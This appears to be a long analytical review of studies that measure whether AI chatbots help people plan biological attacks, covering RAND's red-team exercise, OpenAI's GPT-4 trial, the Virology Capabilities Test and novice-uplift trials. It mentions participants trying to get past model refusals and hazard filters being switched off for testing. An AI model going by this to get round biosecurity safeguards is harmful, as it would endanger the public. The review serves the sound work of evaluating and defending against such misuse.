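RAND randomly assigned whole teams, so the main comparison had 12 independent results, only four of them from the internet-only control group. Random assignment can't reliably balance talent and motivation across so few teams. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario and received the lowest viability score in the control group. That was the only scenario in which both chatbot teams outscored the internet-only team. Without that scenario, the average difference would be nearly −0.6 points instead of −0.22.

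The judging could also have introduced bias. Four of the eight judges came from RAND or Gryphon Scientific, which had supplied all the participants. Mouton and colleagues do not say whether the judges knew which teams had used a chatbot.

The models' refusals make the result harder to interpret. Model A declined many detailed questions, especially about biology, and one team said they "defaulted to using Google instead". Model B refused less often, but it gave useful material in small pieces, and some teams found they had to check its answers. One team was pleased with Model B's information but received the lowest score in the main comparison, so users' impressions were a poor guide to how much the model had helped.

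The exercise therefore tested only chatbots with their safeguards on. It could not distinguish between information a chatbot lacked and information its safeguards blocked. An attacker using a model without safeguards might have done better, although Mouton and colleagues note that unrestricted models of the time might have been less capable.

A single score for the whole plan can also hide where a model helped. Teams with Model A did better on operations and worse on biology, and the two differences nearly cancelled out in the viability score. One of these teams scored 4.50 for operations and only 1.25 for biology. The separate scores are still broad, since each covers many steps. If a chatbot gave good advice about acquiring materials and bad advice about production, the biology score might not change. Mouton and colleagues suggest dividing the criteria further, and OpenAI's GPT-4 trial,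 also from 2024, scored five stages separately. Walsh would also compare why plans failed, which could help in choosing safeguards.

The scores did not directly measure time saved either. A member of one team said that Model A "just saves time" and offered nothing beyond what was in the literature. Saving time could matter a great deal to a real attacker, but it would affect a team's score only if the team used the extra time to improve its plan.

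Some of RAND's conclusions went further than the evidence. The report states that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models available in summer 2023, and Walsh quotes RAND as concluding that such models do not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state actor. He thinks this may be overstated because the exercise covered only planning. A sentence near the end of the report fits the data better: "our results do not and could not disprove the existence of risk."

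### Old models and a reusable method

Newer models have replaced the two that RAND tested, so the scores do not show how much a chatbot would help with attack planning today. Mouton and colleagues expected this and said it was an open question how long their finding would hold.

RAND researchers have since reached more worrying conclusions about newer systems. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue for the claim in their title and call for benchmarks that test whether a model can guide someone through the key elements of success. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software. The agents could take the first steps in using specialised biological tools, which might reduce the expertise a person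 needs. Guest also worked on this study. In August 2026, RAND published nine strategies for reducing the risk of AI-enabled bioweapons, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

The lasting value of the 2024 exercise is its method. RAND compared teams working on the same scenarios, randomly assigned which ones got a chatbot, gave them enough time to do serious work, and had experts judge the finished plans. Other researchers could repeat the exercise with a current model, preferably with many more teams.

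The main obstacle is the time required. Participants could have spent up to 3,600 hours on the 15 plans, not counting the judges' work. Mouton and colleagues suggest giving every team the same starting information, which would save time and remove some irrelevant differences between plans. They also suggest that the judges meet only to discuss serious disagreements, because their scores were mostly close before the discussion.

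RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* describes using software to grade laboratory instructions written by 11 language models, which avoids most of the cost of human judges. The method makes it practical to test many models, but like other benchmarks, it cannot replace a trial with people.

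## OpenAI's GPT-4 trial across five stages, 2024

A week after RAND's results came out, OpenAI published a larger trial that scored five stages of an attack separately instead of grading a whole plan. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that people with GPT-4 wrote slightly more accurate and complete answers than people with only the internet. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. Critics soon disputed whether the correction was appropriate.

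### Who took part and what they could use

One hundred people took part, each working alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional wet-lab experience. The other fifty, whom OpenAI called students, had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each set to use only the internet and the other 25 to use the internet and GPT-4.

The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. For security reasons, OpenAI gave this version only to vetted experts working under supervision, and the students used the standard model. A simple text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Some students also spent a fair amount of time trying to get past the refusals. If experts gained more than students, either their training or the less restricted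 model might therefore explain it. OpenAI's later test of GPT-4o, which reused the five stages, was better designed in this respect because it randomly assigned both experts and novices to the internet, the standard model or a research version, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

The students were older than typical undergraduates, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI found them more educated and experienced than it had expected. About half used language models every day, while very few of the experts did.

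Everyone received some training in using language models. Control participants faced disqualification if they used any generative AI, and a supervisor watched the experts' screens. Participants with GPT-4 did not have to use it. A few ignored it and a few used nothing else, but OpenAI kept them all in the analysis, so the trial measured the effect of access to GPT-4. The model could not browse the web or run data analysis, and OpenAI acknowledges that these tools might have made it noticeably more useful.

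### The tasks and the scoring

Gryphon Scientific, the consulting firm that also worked on RAND's exercise, wrote one task for each stage: ideation (choosing a biological agent), acquisition (obtaining it), magnification (producing enough of it), formulation (preparing and stabilising it for use) and release (spreading it). Participants did all five tasks in random order. They had up to five hours, and the median participant took about three.

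Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that no participant would leave with complete instructions for one weapon. This was a sensible precaution, but it makes the stages harder to compare. If GPT-4 helped more with formulation than with release, the reason could be the stage, the agent or the difficulty of the tasks.

OpenAI used five outcome measures:

| Measure | What it recorded |
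|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the answer included every key step |
| Completeness | Whether it included the details needed to carry out those steps |
| Innovation | Whether it offered a new approach to the task |
| Time | How long the participant took |
| Difficulty | How hard the participant found the task |

Every measure except time used a scale from 1 to 10. An expert from Gryphon graded the first three against a detailed rubric without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert confirmed the grades.

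Under an unusual rule in the accuracy scale, anyone who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced steps in the same part of the task, because in practice the early failure would have stopped them. Walsh objects that a person who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as a person who got nothing right. The rule is reasonable for judging whether an answer would work, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how much someone knows. It also means that a chatbot that corrects one early mistake could raise a score by several points, while one that improves only the later steps might not raise it at all.

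### The average gains

On average, participants with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it by these amounts:

| | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| Students | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

OpenAI's summary gives these averages without confidence intervals, but a footnote allows a rough calculation for accuracy. According to the footnote, a single test of total accuracy, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, would have been significant. If this refers to the experts, who had the larger gain, the 95% interval for their gain was no wider than about −0.2 to 1.9 points. The interval can extend below zero because OpenAI used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and needs less evidence to count as significant. If the students' scores varied about as much, their interval could have been as wide as −0.8 to 1.3 points.

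GPT-4 probably helped the experts at least a little and may have helped them a good deal. The students' result is compatible with moderate help, no effect or somewhat worse performance. The difference between the two groups' gains is even less certain than the gains themselves, so the trial can't establish that experts benefited more.

Another problem with the completeness scores is that, as OpenAI accepts, GPT-4 may have increased how much people recorded more than how much they found out. Chatbots write long answers, whereas people searching the web don't always write down every relevant detail they find. The same could be true of the accuracy scores, to a lesser degree, since they also rewarded people for listing every step.

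OpenAI found no improvement on the other three measures. Innovation scores were low in every group, perhaps because participants could rely on well-known techniques. Each task took about 20 to 30 minutes with or without GPT-4, and participants found the tasks about equally difficult.

### Results at each stage

GPT-4 raised average accuracy at almost every stage for both experts and students. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who published the best-known critique of the trial, cites a count of nine out of ten comparisons favouring GPT-4. Results for single stages are noisier than the overall averages because a person's score on one task varies more than their average over five.

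OpenAI highlights two stages, magnification and formulation, in which students with GPT-4 were about as accurate as experts with only the internet. In formulation, at least, matching the experts did not take a high score, since only one of the 25 experts without GPT-4 scored 8 or more. OpenAI also warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between its students and its experts.

Four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored 8 or more on formulation, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus points out that the experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to succeed, and he finds it shocking that neither OpenAI nor the press mentioned this. The result deserves a follow-up, but it depends on very few people. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 31. Even if GPT-4 had made no difference, random assignment would have put at least four of the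 five high scorers in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

Ideation was the only stage at which more than a handful of people scored 9 or 10. Its task, choosing an agent, seems to have been easier to do well than the later ones, which would leave a chatbot less room to help. At all five stages, more experts scored at least 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but none of these differences was significant. Each group had 25 people, too few to rank the stages by how much GPT-4 helped.

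### Choosing a score that would be worrying

An average gain of 0.88 points could mean that many people improved slightly on bad answers, or that a few produced nearly complete ones. The second would matter much more, so OpenAI also counted how many people reached a score it considered worrying.

In principle, only a score of 10 meant that an answer would work. OpenAI considered scores close to 10 a concern too, so it used 8 as its main cut-off. Outside ideation, too few people scored 9 or 10 for those cut-offs to be informative. Cut-offs of 7 and 8 gave similar results, with experts who had GPT-4 producing more high-scoring answers than experts without it. The difference was moderately large relative to the variation between people, but it was not statistically significant for any single task or for all five tasks together.

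Marcus calls the cut-off arbitrary and says that cut-offs waste information, since they treat a 7 as no better than a 1. Both criticisms are fair. OpenAI had no evidence that an 8 was dangerous and a 7 was safe, and it lists this among the trial's limitations. But an average hides the high scores, so it made sense to report both the average and the results based on the cut-off.

Gupta and colleagues later had experts grade accuracy and completeness for each stage and also estimate the probability that the stage would succeed. A probability is easier to interpret than a score such as 8 out of 10.

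### The dispute over multiple comparisons

OpenAI tested each measure at each stage for each group of participants, making 50 comparisons in total. If GPT-4 had no effect, 50 tests at the usual 5% significance level would still produce two or three significant results on average. Someone who reported only those results could wrongly claim that GPT-4 provided uplift.

OpenAI guarded against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the level falls from 5% to 0.1%. The stricter level makes real effects much harder to detect. Suppose GPT-4 improved scores on one task by 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test would detect it about 87% of the time at the 5% level, but only about 34% of the time at 0.1%. OpenAI says the trial could detect only very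 large effects.

Marcus argues that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He says it suits a search through many unrelated measurements with no clear hypothesis, whereas this trial had an obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. Researchers can check that with a single test on the combined accuracy scores, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the result would have been significant. Marcus concludes that OpenAI under-reported the risk, probably by accident.

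He is right about the main question. The correction makes sense for a claim that GPT-4 helps with formulation in particular, because OpenAI could have picked whichever stage looked worst. It makes much less sense for the claim that GPT-4 improves accuracy overall. But the single test would have been more convincing if OpenAI had committed to it before seeing the results, because anyone who chooses it afterwards already knows that it gives a significant answer.

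Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He compares the experts' improvement at all five stages to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results aren't independent as coin tosses are, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few more of the abler experts, it would tend to do better at every stage. He also complains that OpenAI didn't name its statistical test, but OpenAI states in the appendix that it used a one-sided t-test, with a second method as a check.

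OpenAI had other reasons besides the statistical correction for calling the result inconclusive, and a different test would not have removed them. It considered the sample small, did not know how large a gain would be dangerous, and pointed out that information alone isn't enough to make a weapon.

OpenAI intended the trial as a "tripwire", a warning that a model needs more caution and further testing. It acknowledged in its report that, for this purpose, missing a real danger is probably worse than raising a false alarm, yet standard statistical methods mainly protect against false alarms. OpenAI still described the gains as "at most a mild uplift". The phrase "at most" is hard to defend, since the experts' true gain could have been about twice the measured one.

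Some readers treated this uncertain result as reassuring. The DeepLearning.AI article *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* called the additional risk negligible, and a forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, though the post itself noted that the trial was too small to detect small effects. Peppin and colleagues likewise counted the trial among those that found no statistically significant uplift, which is accurate only with the correction.

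Marcus and OpenAI disagree less about next steps. Marcus wants a larger trial of experts with one test chosen in advance, and OpenAI planned to use its data to work out how many people a future trial would need. Anthropic's later trials of newer models with doctoral-level biologists found clearer gains.

OpenAI suggested that the difference between its conclusion and RAND's might come from its less restricted model, larger sample, different scoring, or use of individuals for a few hours instead of teams for weeks. The two results may not conflict, since both are compatible with a small benefit from AI.

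### What a written answer leaves out

Participants in the trial only wrote answers. They could describe where to get equipment without having the money for it or finding a supplier willing to sell it. They did not have to find a laboratory or keep the work secret.

The trial also did not measure hands-on skill. OpenAI designed its completeness score to capture the tacit details a procedure needs, but the score could capture only the details that people can put into words.

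Laboratory work can take weeks or months, much of it spent finding out why something failed. In a half-hour written task, nothing fails, so nobody needs GPT-4 to diagnose a problem. The trial may therefore have missed some of the most useful help a chatbot can give, as well as the harm it could do by sending someone in the wrong direction for a month. GPT-4 saved no time in the trial, but a task this short can't show whether a chatbot would shorten a long project. Marcus adds that real attackers could work in groups and learn by trial and error.

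OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information was already online, including step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice. Because biological attacks are still rare, it concluded that attackers are more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and expertise. This is plausible, but the scores suggest that information was an obstacle too. Only one in 25 experts scored 8 on formulation without GPT-4, and more should have done so if good instructions were easy to find. Finding the pieces online is evidently easier than turning them into a complete and correct answer in half an hour, a task that chatbots are well suited to.

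## The Virology Capabilities Test and other question benchmarks

In OpenAI's trial, people had to question GPT-4, judge its replies and write an answer. A question benchmark scores the model's own answers instead. *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (2025), by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, introduced the best-known benchmark for biological misuse. The VCT has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. By 2026, the best models were outscoring every virologist who had taken it.

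### How the test works

The researchers came from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC, according to eWeek. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that they developed the questions with 57 virologists. Virologists wrote the questions, and others reviewed them and checked the answers. Some questions include images like those a scientist would see at work.

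SecureBio says the VCT tests the fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge that practical virology requires. The questions cover methods with dual-use potential but exclude general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous, so the VCT is also a proxy.

A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, gives the necessary background and lists several statements about what matters or what to change. The model must select every correct statement and no others. A harmless equivalent would describe a loaf that failed to rise, give the recipe and the kitchen temperature, and list five possible explanations, two of which are correct.

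This format makes scores look low. Someone who judged each of five statements correctly 74% of the time would get the whole question right only about 22% of the time, if the judgements were independent (0.74⁵). Someone who was right about each statement 85% of the time would score about 44%. An improvement of 11 percentage points in judging single statements therefore doubles the score.

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialties. Matching questions to specialties makes the comparison fairer, because an expert on one family of viruses may know little about another. The strict format probably explains much of the low average, though some experts may also have disagreed with the official answers or tried less hard than they would for their own experiments.

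### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, about twice the experts' average. It outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had already matched the median virologist, according to a SecureBio researcher's talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*.

Progress since then has been slower. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. That summer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, again above every expert, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In December, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reported "mixed changes" from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological capabilities.

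The difference between 52% and 54% is too small to mean much. SecureBio gives a margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5, but this seems to reflect repeated runs on the same questions. A model's score could easily differ by several points on another 322 questions of the same kind.

The claim that models beat every expert is stronger than it may look, because experts often answered only some of the questions, which makes their individual scores depend heavily on luck. An expert with a true success rate of 22% who answered 20 questions would have about a one-in-four chance of scoring 30% or higher. As more experts take a test this way, it becomes more likely that one of them will beat the model by chance. This seems to have happened on another SecureBio test, where the only expert to outscore GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions.

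Refusals complicate comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions on SecureBio's molecular biology test and outscored GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. Counting refusals as wrong would understate the model's ability, while leaving them out could overstate it if the model had refused the harder questions. SecureBio also had OpenAI turn off the filters that block hazardous biology queries. This is right for measuring capability, but an ordinary user of the released model might not get the same answers.

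### What other question sets cover

LAB-Bench, which Laurent, Janizek and colleagues published in 2024, covers a wider range of research skills. It has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as searching the literature, reading figures and working with DNA sequences. The part most similar to the VCT is ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find what is wrong with a written laboratory procedure. It depends more on careful reading than the VCT does, and less on experience with a particular kind of virus.

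OpenAI turned ProtocolQA into an open-ended test, in which the model has to propose the correction itself. This is closer to real troubleshooting, where there is no list of possible explanations to choose from, and it seems to be harder for models. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, scored 43.8%, compared with an expert baseline of 54%. The claim that AI now beats experts at troubleshooting therefore depends partly on the question format.

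OpenAI later built its own question set, TroubleshootingBench, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Scientists submitted more than 100 procedures from real laboratory work, and OpenAI kept 52 after experts checked their quality. For each procedure, experts wrote three questions, each of which introduced a mistake and described the result.

In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025), Justen compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight sets of biology questions. The best score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 did about twice as well as the experts. Several models also matched or beat experts on LAB-Bench's questions about cloning, which involves copying and joining pieces of DNA. Justen helped create the VCT, so his VCT result does not independently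 confirm the original finding.

He also found that scores on some older tests, including the biology sections of MMLU (a general knowledge test) and WMDP (a test of knowledge related to weapons), had levelled off well below 100%. He suspected some of the official answers were wrong. If 10% of them were, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 90%, and the test could not measure further progress.

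RAND's *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models* (Dev, Teague and colleagues, 2025) likewise found leading models near or above expert level on tests of biological knowledge. The report covers what models know, whereas RAND's 2024 exercise tested planning.

SecureBio has built three more tests that follow the VCT's model or complement it. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. World-Class Bio covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers viruses that experts consider especially worrying. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on this last test, so there is little sign that models lack practical knowledge of the more dangerous subjects.

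| Question set | What it samples | Best models compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | About 54%, above every expert tested |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | About 60%, above every expert tested |
| World-Class Bio | Rare specialist knowledge | About 68%, above every expert tested |
| LAB-Bench cloning questions | Planning work with DNA | At or above expert level by 2025 |
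| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Correcting written procedures | 43.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex, against 54% for experts |
| MMLU and WMDP, biology sections | General and weapons-related knowledge | Scores had levelled off by 2025 |

Researchers call a test saturated when it can no longer distinguish between strong models. MMLU and WMDP are saturated, but the VCT is not, because the best models still get nearly half its questions wrong. However, the VCT can no longer show how far models are from expert level, which was probably its most useful function for policy.

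### From a high score to a dangerous beginner

AI Frontiers published its commentary the week the VCT came out and warned that AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". This relies on the argument that expertise is a barrier to misuse, since virologists need years of training before they can work with dangerous viruses. If a chatbot can troubleshoot better than a virologist, an amateur who uses one might not need that training.

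The VCT supports part of this argument. An isolated beginner has no experienced colleague to give troubleshooting advice when an experiment fails. The scores are good evidence that a model can often give such advice when it has a clear description of the problem.

A beginner may not be able to provide that description. Virologists wrote the VCT's questions and knew which details to include. Someone new to the work might not notice a problem until days later, or might report the colour of the liquid but forget to mention the temperature. The VCT also gives the model a list of possible explanations to consider. A good chatbot can ask for missing details, which might make it more useful in conversation than on a test, but the VCT doesn't measure this either.

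A large gain on a benchmark could produce only a small gain in the laboratory, because the user also has to understand the advice, decide whether to trust it and carry it out. Suppose that a beginner notices half of the problems that arise, describes half of those well enough, and correctly carries out half of the fixes that a chatbot recommends. If the chatbot is right 54% of the time, the beginner will solve about 7% of the problems (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.54). With a perfect chatbot, the beginner would still solve only 12.5%. If training raised each of the beginner's three rates to 80%, the beginner would solve about 28% with the original chatbot. These numbers are invented, and a chatbot could also improve the beginner's rates by teaching the beginner what to look for.

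Like OpenAI's written trial, the VCT doesn't require anyone to obtain materials or do physical work. AI Frontiers' account implies that training gave virologists access to viruses as well as knowledge. A chatbot might replace some of that knowledge but can't provide access to viruses. Because the VCT's questions focus on laboratory work, a high score is weak evidence of how much a model could help with planning or release.

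The comparison with experts can also mislead. A virologist who scores 22% on written questions can still run experiments, because they can look at the cells, repeat a step, try two fixes at once or ask a colleague. The VCT compares the model with what that person can do alone with a browser, so it does not show that the model could replace them in a laboratory.

Trials with real users have since tested parts of this inference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert baselines, so a benchmark's lack of human users matters less when the task is answering questions. For physical work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a gap between models' benchmark results and their usefulness to novices. A high benchmark score is therefore a good reason to run a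 trial, but it is a poor substitute for the trial's result. Developers also treat high scores as one reason to add safeguards.

### What models still get wrong with laboratory data

Most benchmarks give the model a well-defined problem. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), which introduces 750 research tasks written by experts, argues that most biology benchmark questions are narrow and test only knowledge, while real research is often ambiguous. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, about his company Benchling's test of laboratory troubleshooting, Singhal similarly argues that a textbook can explain a gene-editing technique but can't teach someone to work out why their cells died.

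OpenAI released BioBasicsBench in November 2026 to test how well AI agents interpret raw experimental data in 100 routine wet-lab tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that daily laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. Many benchmarks use charts and images that scientists chose for their papers because they show a result clearly. A model could learn to read these well and still struggle with the blurred or contradictory results that never reach a journal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short.

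*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the data company Gamow Labs and unrelated to LAB-Bench, documents some specific failures. It contains 20 tasks built from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. Each agent received the evidence that scientists had at the time and had to say what should happen next. Reilly and colleagues graded each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

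GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. Across the five agents tested, the success rate was 47% on criteria about identifying something, but only 21% on those that involved choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In one task, the agents had to use graphs of fragment sizes to choose between two ways of preparing DNA. All five chose the method whose graph had its main peak at a larger size, and overlooked a broad shoulder beside the peak, which showed that much of the DNA remained uncut. In another task, four of the five designed the experiment that the laboratory considered most important, but ranked it second.

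These results probably somewhat understate the agents' ability. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that was too easy, which lowers scores, and they treated the laboratory's decision as correct even though other scientists might have chosen differently. Gamow Labs also sells data for improving AI at this kind of work, so it benefits from showing that the agents are weak at it. Still, the mistake about the DNA graphs is hard to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

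Some newer tests try to measure judgement without relying on published answers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not made public, so models can't have memorised them, as they may have with the answers to older benchmarks. However, 21 results can reveal only large differences between models.

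Reilly and colleagues also tested whether the agents lacked the necessary knowledge. They took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint for each, pointing it to evidence it already had. In the DNA task, the hint was to judge each graph by its whole distribution of sizes. The model then got all five decisions right, though they ran each task only once.

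This suggests that how much a model helps may depend heavily on who uses it. SecureBio's experts similarly found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave them meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. A trained biologist might notice the shoulder on the graph and tell the model to look again, while a beginner would probably accept the wrong choice and work with badly prepared DNA for the next week.

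## Novices with AI on computer-based biology tasks, 2026

A model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test does not show how much of its skill a beginner could use. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices questions from that test and seven other task sets, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Overall, their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which does not mean they answered 4.16 times as many questions correctly. The models usually scored higher on their own than novices did using them.

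### Novices, tasks and time

The researchers came from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley. All 57 participants were novices in biology, but the 47 who did the programming tasks knew Python. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, some participants had experience evaluating or prompting language models, so they may have used the models better than a typical beginner would. One participant's notes also mention past wet-lab work.

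| Task set | What it tests | Questions or tasks | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical knowledge of working with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | General research skills | 28 | 1.5 hours |
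| World-Class Bio | Research questions with several parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Programming for biology | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | One long design problem | 1 | 13 hours |

The time limits were generous compared with OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, which allowed five hours for all five of its tasks. In this study, a novice could spend an hour and a half on a single question. Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best answer and their confidence in it. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last entry.

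With AI, participants could choose among several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about a third of all messages. Without AI, they had the ordinary internet and no language model.

Participants alternated between the two conditions from one task to the next instead of being randomly assigned to one group, so the researchers could compare people partly with themselves. This was sensible for the question sets, which had only ten participants, too few for random assignment to balance ability. But someone could learn a concept from a chatbot and use it on the next task without one. The trial also relied on participants' honesty about staying off chatbots. Carrying over knowledge or secretly using a chatbot would make the measured uplift too small.

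### From 5% and 17% to 4.16

After adjusting for variability, Zhang and colleagues estimated accuracy at about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. These figures give a ratio of about 3.5, which is lower than 4.16.

The difference arises because the paper's figure is a ratio of odds. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 5 to 95, or 0.053. At 17.5%, they are 17.5 to 82.5, or 0.212, which is about four times as high. Rounding accounts for the remaining gap from the paper's figure. The paper also labels its interval as an odds-ratio interval. "Times more accurate" is therefore wrong, and "about three and a half times as accurate" would be correct.

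If accuracy without AI was exactly 5%, the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to an accuracy with AI of 12% to 27%, a gain of 7 to 22 percentage points. Even the low end more than doubles a novice's chance of answering correctly, so there is little doubt that AI helped.

The overall figure of 17% for novices with AI looks low, because they averaged at least 25% on six of the eight sets. The adjustment is probably part of the reason. Models of this kind average the logarithm of the odds, which gives very hard questions more weight. Someone who gets 60% of easy questions right and 2% of an equal number of hard ones has an ordinary average of 31%, but averaging the log-odds gives 15%. The 17% is therefore closer to a novice's chance of answering a typical question correctly than to an overall exam mark.

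Gupta and colleagues list the 4.16 as "accuracy uplift" in the same column as 2.53, a ratio from an Anthropic trial of Claude Opus 4, although the two numbers measure different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of this problem, objecting that "uplift" does not specify the quantity being estimated. Chan and colleagues also say that estimates from written, computer-based and wet-lab studies should not be compared directly.

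### Where the gains were large and where they were not

On the VCT, novices averaged 5.1% accuracy without AI and 27.7% with it. The 5.1% is close to guessing. If a question lists five statements, there are 31 ways to select at least one of them, so a random choice would be right about 3% of the time. An hour and a half with a search engine helped most novices very little on these questions. Novices with AI also scored higher when the researchers gave partial credit, so the gain does not depend on the strict marking.

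The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test showed a similar gain, from 10.4% to 41.3%.

The largest difference was on one of the three ABC-Bench tasks, where the average score was 16.7% without AI and 77.8% with it. Fifteen people attempted each programming task, and these percentages match one success among six people without AI and seven among nine with it. If those were the counts, AI very probably helped, but the size of the effect is highly uncertain. Novices with AI also did better on a second task, programming a laboratory robot. Nobody scored on the third task, with or without AI.

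Long-Form Virology was the exception. Novices averaged 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think AI didn't help here because they had given everyone the key research paper, so participants only had to understand the method rather than find it. One participant without AI wrote that the good documentation made a model less necessary than on other tasks.

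This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding and digesting information. When the researchers ran models on the same problem without the paper, the models consistently found the relevant literature, so giving the paper to the control group removed a step where AI would probably have helped. But the result is noisy. The AI group did better on one of the six parts and worse on three, and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for the last part.

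### Beating the experts

Four of the task sets had scores from experts who used the internet but not AI. Novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The novices scored 27.7% on the VCT, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with 31.0%. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, experts scored 32.5% and novices 25.3%.

The lead over experts on the VCT is less certain than the gain over other novices. With only 60 questions, a difference of 5.5 points could easily be due to chance. The two groups also answered different sets of questions, with the experts' chosen to match their specialties and the novices' sampled from the whole test.

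Because the experts had no AI, the comparison shows only that a novice with a good model can match an expert with a browser on written questions. An expert with AI might do much better than either, so training may still matter when both have a model.

The novices were overconfident in their answers. When novices with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without AI. AI therefore made the novices' confidence slightly more realistic, while also raising it. But someone who used AI to plan laboratory work would still be wrong more than half the time when they felt certain.

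### Models did better without the novices

In this trial, models also attempted the tasks alone, a comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. On most sets of tasks, the best model alone scored higher than the novices who were using models. It scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, compared with 25.3% for the novices, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2%. A novice who had copied the best model's answers to the molecular biology questions would have scored nearly twice as high.

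Part of the gap arises because novices had to choose among several models without knowing which was best. On the pathogen test, where the paper gives the average across models, novices scored 41.3% and the average model scored 41.1%.

The notes novices wrote after each task show that 83.1% of them checked the models' output at least once, and 51.9% were unsure which of several conflicting answers to trust. One participant working on a VCT question wrote that Claude missed a problem that Gemini explained, and did outside research to settle the disagreement. Checking is careful, but someone who cannot judge the evidence may reject a right answer as readily as a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

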